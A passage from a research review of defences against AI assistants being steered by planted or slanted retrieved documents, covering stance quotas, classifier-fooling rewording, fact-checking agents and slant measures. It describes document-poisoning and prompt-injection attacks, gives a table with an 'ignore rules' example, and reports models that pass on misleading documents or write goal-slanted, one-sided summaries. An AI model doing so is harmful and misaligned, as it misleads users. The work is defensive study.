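The quota produced most of the improvement, and the warning also brought the scores closer to zero. At all four planted shares, the full method moved the score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero, although the evidence for an improvement was weak at the lowest share.

The quota clearly beat diversity reranking when the planted documents were opposing, but when they were supporting, the difference could be due to chance. In both cases diversity reranking let through slightly fewer planted documents than the quota did, so the number of planted documents can't fully explain the quota's advantage. Documents on the same side can differ greatly in wording and argument, and diversity reranking would treat them as varied.

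The defence takes little computing time. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or 16%. When nothing was planted, the defence didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, and an automatic rating of how well answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5.

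The four other models still had a small skew with the full defence, scoring +0.045 to +0.063 after supporting documents were planted. The models' own leanings might explain this. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) also took their questions from ProCon, and found that five models given no documents favoured the "pro" side on 58% to 79% of issues.

A score near zero also doesn't show that individual answers are balanced. A system that gave 105 strongly supporting answers and 105 strongly opposing ones would score 0, the same as one that gave 210 neutral answers. The improved coverage rating is better evidence that individual answers became more balanced, but it comes from the test with nothing planted.

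### Text that reports facts without arguing

All the planted documents that people checked took a clear side, so they were arguments rather than neutral reports. One, in favour of electronic voting machines, includes the sentence "Machine voting with a verifiable paper trail is the superior path." The results therefore show that the defence works against one-sided arguments, but not whether it works against text like the edited hospital memo, which recommends nothing.

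Under a strict reading of natural language inference, that memo is neutral. Its six findings, alone or together, don't imply that the hospital should buy the scanner, because the decision also depends on what the board values. A classifier trained on stance examples may learn to detect support weaker than strict implication. But the neutral examples in Yang and colleagues' data all came from Wikipedia, while the supporting and opposing ones came from a debate site, so a classifier could score 0.97 on neutral documents partly by recognising encyclopedia prose.

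Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by also training the classifier on a calmer, encyclopedia-style paraphrase of every training document. They don't report its accuracy on the paraphrases separately. Unlike the memo, a paraphrased argument may also still include an explicit conclusion.

News articles are a closer match to neutral factual text. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, collected 2,000 Korean articles on 47 issues, such as a ban on dog meat. They point out that journalists often avoid open judgments and convey a stance through their choice of sources and framing. Of 323 articles that human annotators labelled supportive, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 128 as neutral and 48 as opposed, so it got fewer than half right. Their method, which first labels parts of an article such as the opening paragraph and the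 quotations, raised accuracy across all three labels to 68%. The annotators labelled only analysis and opinion pieces, so the test left out straight news, which is the plainest text.

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, measured how stance detection changes as a text becomes less direct. They scored each text from 0 to 4 on seven kinds of difficulty, including whether it names the subject, whether it expresses its stance indirectly and how much background knowledge it requires. They then combined the scores:

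difficulty = 0.65 × (average score ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (highest score ÷ 4)

On texts that took a side, accuracy was 75.5% when difficulty was below 0.45, 60.5% between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32.3% above 0.70. In the hardest group of tweets, 68 of the 87 opposing tweets were labeled "none". For this group, prompts with added examples, Wikipedia articles or a debate between models did no better than a plain prompt.

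The edited memo would probably not be among the hardest texts, because it names the scanner and stays on the subject. If a rater gave it 4 for indirectness, 3 for ambiguity, 2 for background knowledge, 1 for missing context and 0 for the rest, the average would be 1.43 and its difficulty 0.58, which is in the middle group. This is only a rough guide, because Niu and Zhang tested short social media posts and comments, using older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A "none" label can also be correct, as it was for 250 of the 288 hardest comments in their other main dataset.

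*Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding outside information made language models worse at stance detection, and that the labels they assigned could follow the stance or sentiment of that information.

### Mistaking the target of criticism

A classifier can also mislabel a document that clearly takes a side. Yang and colleagues describe a question on electronic voting machines for which the search returned plenty of documents on each side. The classifier labelled the five documents selected under the quota as two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, but four supported voting machines and one was neutral. The two mislabelled documents argued for voting machines by attacking online voting, which the classifier mistook for opposition to voting machines. All four supporting documents were planted, one more than the model would have received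 without the defence.

At least one of the five selected documents was mislabelled for 30.5% of questions when supporting documents were planted and 23.3% when opposing ones were. The average stance scores for these questions stayed close to zero under the full defence, but the groups were too small to rule out moderate effects.

An attacker could try to cause these errors deliberately. *Stance Detection Benchmark* (2020) reports that stance classifiers scored lower after changes as simple as added negations and misspellings. In *StanceAttack*, Zhao and Caragea (2026) used ChatGPT to reword texts so that trained classifiers mislabelled them, though human readers judged the meaning unchanged. He, Tang and Chen (2026), in *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, obtained similar results against both small trained classifiers and prompted language models. Neither team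 attacked Yang and colleagues' classifier. But if rewording could make that classifier label a supporting document as an opposing one, the quota would give the document a place meant for the other side.

### When the labels don't fit the documents

The selection rule determines what would happen if the hospital used this defence. The table assumes that the classifier labels plain reports as neutral.

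| What the search returns | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Arguments on both sides, with the edited memo as the highest-ranked neutral document | Two arguments for, two against, and the memo |
| Plain reports only | The top five documents, exactly as without the quota |
| Arguments for the purchase and plain reports, but no arguments against | Two arguments for, one plain report, and the next two documents in rank order |

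In the first case, the memo takes the place meant for an impartial document. If the four arguments cancel out, the memo can still tip the answer towards buying. The warning against relying on "a single lengthy or emphatic document" may not help, because the memo is neither lengthy nor emphatic.

The quota limits the damage, since at most one such memo normally gets in. In the second case it offers no protection, because there are no arguments to balance. This may be the most realistic case for a hospital, whose files probably contain more test results and price lists than arguments.

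In the third case, the quota can't supply a side that the collection lacks. Yang and colleagues didn't encounter this problem, because ProCon publishes arguments on both sides of every topic. Their system failed to fill the quota in only ten of 420 cases, each time because it found no neutral document. For example, on selling birth control over the counter, it found only arguments for and against, so it gave the fifth place to a third supporting argument. Missing sides are more common elsewhere, as Naphade found when searching the web for both answers to disputed questions.

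Yang and colleagues tested none of the cases in the table. Researchers could test them directly by planting documents that are written in plain prose but report only favourable findings, then recording the classifier's labels and the model's answers.

### Whether balanced documents produce balanced answers

A model may weigh documents unevenly even when they are correctly labelled and both sides are represented. Triedman and Shmatikov found that a single document can outweigh several others. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. After they added one argument in favour, it did so only 6.7% of the time. Retrieving two documents for each side may therefore not give the sides equal influence.

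Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied models that judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. Xu gave them 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, with the dataset's evidence. One was "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered, with 96% confidence, that the evidence refuted the claim.

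In the main test, four newer judges gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims, even though the prompt told them not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side and gave three worked examples. When the prompt only named and briefly explained the four answers, they gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64%.

Xu then asked each judge to list the supporting and the refuting evidence before giving a verdict with that list in view.

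| Judge | One-sided verdicts without a list | One-sided verdicts with a list | One-sided verdicts despite opposing evidence in the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

Having the judges list the evidence before giving a verdict reduced one-sided verdicts in three of the four. But in the two strongest judges, about two-thirds of the remaining one-sided verdicts came after the judge had listed evidence for the other side, usually two items. Listing also made GPT-5.6 Terra overcautious, and it wrongly called one-sided evidence conflicting in 20% of cases, up from 9%.

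This is good evidence that a model can identify both sides and still report only one. It is less clear how often that is a mistake. A judge that lists two weak objections and then rules for the stronger side may be reasoning well. The dataset's labels are also uncertain, since two people who reviewed 20 of the claims did not both label any of them as conflicting. Xu's judges also had to choose one of four labels, whereas an assistant writing a paragraph can mention an objection and still reach a conclusion.

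### The false-balance objection

Sometimes the evidence really is one-sided, but the defence treats any one-sided set of documents as a sign of trouble. Suppose a patient asks whether the eye disease is contagious, and 18 of the 20 retrieved documents say it is not, while two from an alternative-medicine site say it is. If there were some neutral material further down the ranking, the model would receive two documents on each side under the quota, along with the warning to weigh both sides even-handedly.

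Journalists call this false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one, and notes that it often comes from a sincere wish to be fair. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists it as a manipulative technique because it gives a fringe view undeserved legitimacy.

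The quota could also help an attacker who holds such a view. Choosing five of the 20 documents at random would include, on average, half a document from the alternative-medicine site, while the quota includes two. The quota protects against someone who floods a collection with documents, but it also guarantees space to someone who plants just two on an otherwise settled question.

Language models may not need this push towards balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about science, and none responded with false balance. One, a Llama model, used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. A balancing system could undo this resistance by giving the model material that makes the question look open.

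The quota could instead be proportional, so that a view with 90% of the evidence gets about 90% of the places. But the system can't take that proportion from the documents it retrieved, because an attacker can change it by planting more documents. It would need an outside estimate, such as a systematic review of the research, and few questions have one.

### Deciding which questions are contested

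Yang and colleagues respond by restricting the method to contested questions, which they define as those with no widely accepted answer and evidence for more than one position. The objection is much weaker for these questions. People also seem to like balanced answers on political questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants rated AI answers on 20 political issues, and balanced answers were the most successful at winning approval from both sides on 60% of the issues. Approval doesn't establish accuracy, though, because an answer can please both sides by leaving out a fact that one of them dislikes.

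Someone has to decide which questions are contested before the restriction can be applied. Yang and colleagues relied on ProCon's editors, which was reasonable for an experiment, but no public list will include whether a particular hospital should buy a particular scanner. A system could instead look for disagreement among the retrieved documents, but then two planted documents could make a settled question appear contested. Relying on opinion polls could also make a settled question appear contested, because the public can be divided on something that researchers have settled.

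The model could also decide whether a question is contested. The warning already leaves this partly to the model, since it calls for a balanced answer only if the question is "genuinely contested". But the quota has already determined the documents by then, so the model would need to decide before they are selected. Yang and colleagues tested only controversial questions, so their results don't show whether a model could do this reliably.

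Many questions are only partly contested. Whether to sell birth control over the counter depends on how much people value easy access and on how often users would overlook a medical reason not to take it. The second part is factual, and the evidence may favor one side. A system could balance the documents on values and use the best available evidence for the facts. In the scanner example, board members may reasonably disagree about how many false alarms to accept in exchange for a shorter examination, but they don't need two documents on each side about whether the trial found a detection rate of 90%.

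## Checks on claims, sources and slant

A stance quota can do little about a memo that takes no side, but other defences don't depend on a text's stance. An AI assistant that retrieves the edited hospital memo could check whether its claims are true, find out who wrote it, try to infer what the writer wanted, or compare it with the hospital's full file. The table shows what each check could do about the five means of steering if it worked well. "General caution" means the reader has a reason to discount the text but doesn't learn what is wrong with it.

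| What the assistant checks | Selection | Omission | Ordering | Framing | Inferred connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each claim is true | No | Only with a search for missing context | No | No | Only if someone writes out the implied claim |
| Who wrote the text | General caution | General caution | General caution | General caution | General caution |
| What the writer intended | General caution | General caution | General caution | General caution | General caution |
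| How the text compares with the full file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely |

### Checking claims

Schlichtkrull classifies attacks on AI systems by how the text reaches the model and by whether it contains instructions or only data.

| | The attacker talks to the model | The attacker leaves a document for the model to find |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A user orders the model to drop its rules | A recipe page includes a command to send bitcoin |
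| Data | A user tells a touching story to get forbidden information | A page offers free flights for life in return for a payment |

Attacks by content are in the bottom right cell, and defences that search documents for hidden commands miss them. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents copy the work of professional fact-checkers instead, in five steps:

1. Claim prioritisation: choose the claims that are worth the cost of checking, such as the scanner's detection rate.
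2. Evidence retrieval: search for other documents that bear on those claims, including published fact-checks.
3. Source criticism: investigate how reliable the sources are.
4. Veracity analysis: weigh the evidence and decide whether to believe the claim, with a plan for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Communication: tell the user what the agent accepted or rejected, and why.

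The accompanying experiment had 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each one, a model doing research for a user found a misleading document and decided whether to pass it on. Schlichtkrull then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows the percentage of documents that the 19 models passed on.

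| Added information | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| Fact-check | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 5% | 31.7% |

Models differed most on health and finance. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest rate without added information, passed on none of the health documents but all ten of the charity appeals.

These results show that models can use a good fact-check, but the experiment supplied one every time. A deployed agent would have to find its own evidence, and Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems judged only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. Every document was also an attack, so a model could have scored perfectly by rejecting anything with a warning attached. *Beyond Belief* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should measure harmful actions and completed legitimate tasks together.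 It also found that models can act on false notices they explicitly distrust, so lowering a model's trust in a document may not change what it does.

Telling a model to be sceptical had less effect than giving it evidence. Grok 3 passed on 91.7% of the documents under a plain prompt and 65% under its official prompt, which includes advice such as "do not blindly trust sources". Removing that advice raised the figure to 70%, a difference of only three documents.

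### When every claim is true

The attacks in this experiment contained claims that the fact-checks could refute. One attack describes an investment fund with "consistent 8-12% monthly returns" and a minimum investment of $5,000. A tone filter would remove little of that text, but checking the returns could expose it.

A fact-checker would confirm every claim in the edited hospital memo, including the 90%, the 4 minutes and the price. The assistant might then trust the memo more, although four findings are still missing. The drop from 88% to 39% therefore doesn't carry over to documents in which every sentence is true. Researchers also seem to have given little attention to defences against such documents. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, finds that defences against manipulated content concentrate on machine-written misinformation and on text disguised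 to evade detection.

Published fact-checks would probably not help either. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that fact-checkers investigate claims they consider worth checking and don't publish every result, so most published checks are about false or misleading claims. They are unlikely to cover an accurate statement about a scanner.

Professional fact-checkers consider missing context. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) gives a rating scale on which "Half True" covers statements that leave out important details. A checker could give that rating to "the scanner detected 90% of cases", but only after finding the omitted 92% figure, so the check is as difficult as any other search for missing facts.

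Automated systems often split a text into separate claims before checking it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that this may preserve the text's truth but lose what it implies. The memo's two statements about Northfield are both true when checked separately, and neither suggests a cause. To check the implied connection, a checker would have to write out "The scanner reduced late diagnoses at Northfield" and test that, much as the Grounded Monitor tests a claim that someone has already specified.

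Formal methods are strongest on arithmetic. According to the same survey, VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. Such a system would catch a wrong price in the memo, but the memo's price is correct.

### Warnings about the source

A source warning might still help when the statements are true, because it doesn't depend on finding an error. In the earlier example of four favourable findings and one adverse, knowing that the enthusiast had chosen them lowered the justified confidence from 89% to 69% or even 50%. The warning also gives a reason to distrust the order and framing, since the enthusiast chose those too. But it doesn't reveal that the present examination detects 92% of cases.

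*Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it was privately funded. The board would probably react the same way to learning that the manufacturer paid for the trial.

The wording of a warning probably matters. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning that language models may present information selectively, and a specific one which added that the AI had instructions to persuade people to agree, or to disagree, with a particular statement. Only the specific warning shows readers which way to correct. Similarly, "the eye department wrote this memo and wants the scanner" gives the assistant a reason to lower its estimate, while "this memo may be biased" doesn't show which way to adjust it.

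Schlichtkrull's average of 15% with a source warning may not fully apply here, though. Those warnings concerned the sources of scams and misinformation, which an agent should usually reject. The eye department has an interest in the purchase, but it also knows more about eye disease than anyone else in the hospital. An assistant that rejected the department's memo would lose six true findings, so the assistant should discount the memo somewhat and look for the rest of the evidence. The experiment didn't test that response because it allowed only acceptance or rejection.

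Checking the source also fails if the source looks trustworthy. Schlichtkrull notes that financial fraudsters sometimes build a good reputation before they use it to steal.

### Judging intent

A system could also try to infer the writer's purpose from the text. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on fabricated evidence. Their framework, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims that GPT-4.1 wrote from real news articles, each with three pieces of invented support. One model role drafted the evidence, another criticised its authenticity, and a third rewrote it in response. In one example, a story that a famous portrait shows Bonnie Prince Charlie as a woman is supported by an invented X-ray analysis.

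Seven model configurations rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5. In the defence, called Deceptive Intent Shielding, an analyst model reads the claim and the evidence and writes a warning about the evidence's purpose. The system places this warning before the evidence. The table shows GPT-5's average belief in the most subtle claims.

| What GPT-5 read with the claim | Belief, from 1 to 5 |
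|---|---|
| No evidence | 1.94 |
| First drafts of the evidence | 1.72 |
| Evidence after three rounds of rewriting | 3.91 |
| The same, with warnings by Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 |
| The same, with warnings by GPT-5 | 3.37 |
| The same, with warnings by GPT-4.1 | 2.81 |

Crude evidence slightly lowered belief, but the polished version doubled it. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective warnings, perhaps because it had also written the evidence. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from judging intent, because the warnings can also resemble fact-checks. The one about the portrait, for example, says that no credible scholarship supports the claim.

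The larger problem is that the analyst would probably warn against honest evidence too. It is prompted to issue a warning if the evidence "implies that the claim is true", which good evidence for a true claim also does. To show that models can recognise deceptive intent, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it labelled about 99% as directly or indirectly supporting the claim. But this measures support, which honest advocates also provide, rather than deceptive intent. Every claim in the test was false, so any defence that reduced belief in everything would have looked successful.

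A model that looks for misleading claims may also suspect accurate ones. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading each claim was in a set already checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 92% of the claims PolitiFact had judged false or mostly false, but cleared only 52% of those judged true or mostly true. It might do better on ordinary documents, because even PolitiFact's true claims had seemed doubtful enough for someone to check.

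An intent judge can also be too generous. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower than people did. How suspicious a judge is may therefore depend largely on its prompt.

Asking whether the memo is deceptive may be the wrong test, because the enthusiast may sincerely believe that the hospital needs the scanner. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes a more useful kind of vigilance, in which listeners decide how far to change their minds based on the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The assistant could use this approach to discount the memo without accusing anyone of deception. To check that it doesn't discount too much, researchers could give it honest evidence for true claims and measure how far its belief in them falls.

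It also helps to ask separately whether a text persuades and whether it misleads. In the JANUS experiment, which gave models institutional goals, Giannouris and colleagues showed two annotators pairs of summaries of the same six facts, one neutral and one written to serve a goal. The annotators, who could see all the facts, chose which summary was more likely to make a reader act as the institution wanted, and which gave a more favourable impression than the facts warranted. They could also answer "neither".

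| Pairs of summaries | Goal-driven summary more persuasive | Goal-driven summary more misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 pairs with the most measured distortion | 80% | 56% |
| The 25 pairs with the least | 50% | 14% |

In the pairs with the least distortion, the annotators often found the goal-driven summary more persuasive but rarely more misleading. They could make that distinction because they had all the facts.

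### Measuring slant against the file

JANUS uses five measures of distortion. Selection is the difference between the shares of favourable and adverse facts that a text includes:

selection = favourable facts included ÷ all favourable facts − adverse facts included ÷ all adverse facts

Emphasis compares how much text the writer gives to each side, counting only text that states one of the facts:

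emphasis = (length of favourable text − length of adverse text) ÷ (length of favourable text + length of adverse text)

Ordering is the share of pairs in which a favourable fact comes before an adverse one. Specificity is the share of the file's numbers that the text leaves out, so a higher score means a less specific text. Framing is the average of the scores a language model gives each statement, which are 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal.

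The hospital's file has five findings on each side. The enthusiast's first memo has 63 words on favourable findings and 12 on the price, and the edited version has 55 and 10.

| Measure | Enthusiast's memo | Edited memo |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8 |
| Emphasis | (63 − 12) ÷ 75 = 0.68 | (55 − 10) ÷ 65 = 0.69 |
| Ordering | 5 of 5 pairs = 1 | 5 of 5 pairs = 1 |
| Specificity | 1 of 7 numerals missing = 0.14 | 1 of 7 numerals missing = 0.14 |
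| Framing | 1 | 0 |

Removing the evaluative language lowers the framing score from its maximum to zero and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. A summary that gave all ten findings in random order and in similar detail would score about 0 on every measure except ordering, where it would average 0.5. JANUS reports how far each score differs from that of a neutral summary by the same model.

The measures have gaps. The selection measure weights every fact equally, so a memo that omitted only the false alarms would score 0.2, the same as one that omitted only who paid for the trial. No measure covers inferred connections. The framing measure compares a memo's wording with the file's, so it counts "detected 90% of cases", a phrase from the file, as neutral.

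When Giannouris and colleagues gave models a goal, a check that only counted facts would have passed nearly all of the summaries. The models still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% under neutral prompts. Order and wording changed more, as described earlier, and seven of the 12 model configurations also gave significantly more space to the favourable facts. One summary described a health plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network as an "emergency safety net".

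The finding may not hold for longer files. Each scenario had only six short facts, which fit easily into a summary. A model reducing thirty findings to one page would have to drop most of them, and a goal might then affect its choice much more. The framing scores are also less reliable than the counts of facts. The small model that produced both agreed with a human check on 97.8% of decisions about whether a sentence stated a fact, but on only 79% of framing scores.

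Giannouris and colleagues reduced the shift in framing by telling two small models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any benefit, cost or risk. The shift fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 in Llama 3.1 8B. A hospital could add this instruction to its own assistant, but not to a model that someone else uses to write a memo.

### Auditing with information manipulation theory

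*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of equal weights. It checks a model's response against the information in its prompt, using the four categories of McCornack's information manipulation theory: Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner.

One model splits the information into single facts and gives each a weight *w* of 1 if it is peripheral, 2 if it is auxiliary and 3 if it is decisive. Another model scores how badly the response distorts each fact in each category, from 0 to 1. The average of the four scores is *m*, and the overall result is

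deception index = sum of (*w* × *m*) ÷ sum of *w*

Suppose an auditor applies this to the edited hospital memo, giving the four missing findings a weight of 3 and the other six a weight of 2. If each missing finding scores 1 for Quantity and 0 for everything else, its *m* is 0.25. The index is then (4 × 3 × 0.25) ÷ (4 × 3 + 6 × 2) = 0.125. Even a text that omitted every fact would reach only 0.25 when scored this way. A threshold chosen to catch fabrications could therefore miss a text that misleads only by omission.

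Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses that two people had labelled as deceptive or honest. With GPT-4o as the auditor, DECOR separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.899 when GPT-4o judged each response directly. Removing the weights lowered the AUROC to 0.910, and also removing the step that splits the information into facts lowered it to 0.891. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, DECOR reached 0.974. On 47 longer conversations, DECOR with GPT-4o scored only 0.654, which was still better than the alternatives.

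Most of this evidence is about catching lies. The test prompts asked for things like a fake award or an invented illness, and often stated the deceptive aim outright. Removing the Quality category, which covers falsehood, reduced performance the most.

Two of DECOR's mistakes are more relevant to neutral factual text. In one, it flagged an honest announcement that a person would "focus on personal well-being", treating the phrase as a false hint of illness. In the other, it gave a score of zero throughout to a response in which a salesperson admitted that a product was not made for sensitive skin but still steered a customer with sensitive skin towards it. Like the hospital memo, that response used accurate statements to mislead.

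### Where the file comes from

JANUS and DECOR both need a record of the available facts. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which builds a benchmark of misleading news previews, likewise uses the full article to establish what each preview omitted. Deciding which side each fact favours is less of an obstacle. In JANUS, a language model given one fact and the institution's goal recovered the intended label 95% of the time.

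A hospital whose assistant summarises its files has the originals to compare with the summaries, so it could measure their slant directly. Someone reading a page on the open web usually has only the page, so a checklist can show them what to look for but can't supply the answers.

Other reports can partly replace the record. The system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news item with other coverage and has a language model infer why the item left something out. This works only if the other reports are independent, since copies of Northfield's announcement would all lack the same figures. Schlichtkrull also warns that attackers can plant material in the sources a fact-checker relies on.

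The trial report would be the most useful document for the scanner example. It should contain three of the four missing findings, namely the 92%, the false alarms and who paid. Adding these would lower the edited memo's selection score from 0.8 to 0.2. The assistant would still need figures from other hospitals to learn that late diagnoses fell there too.
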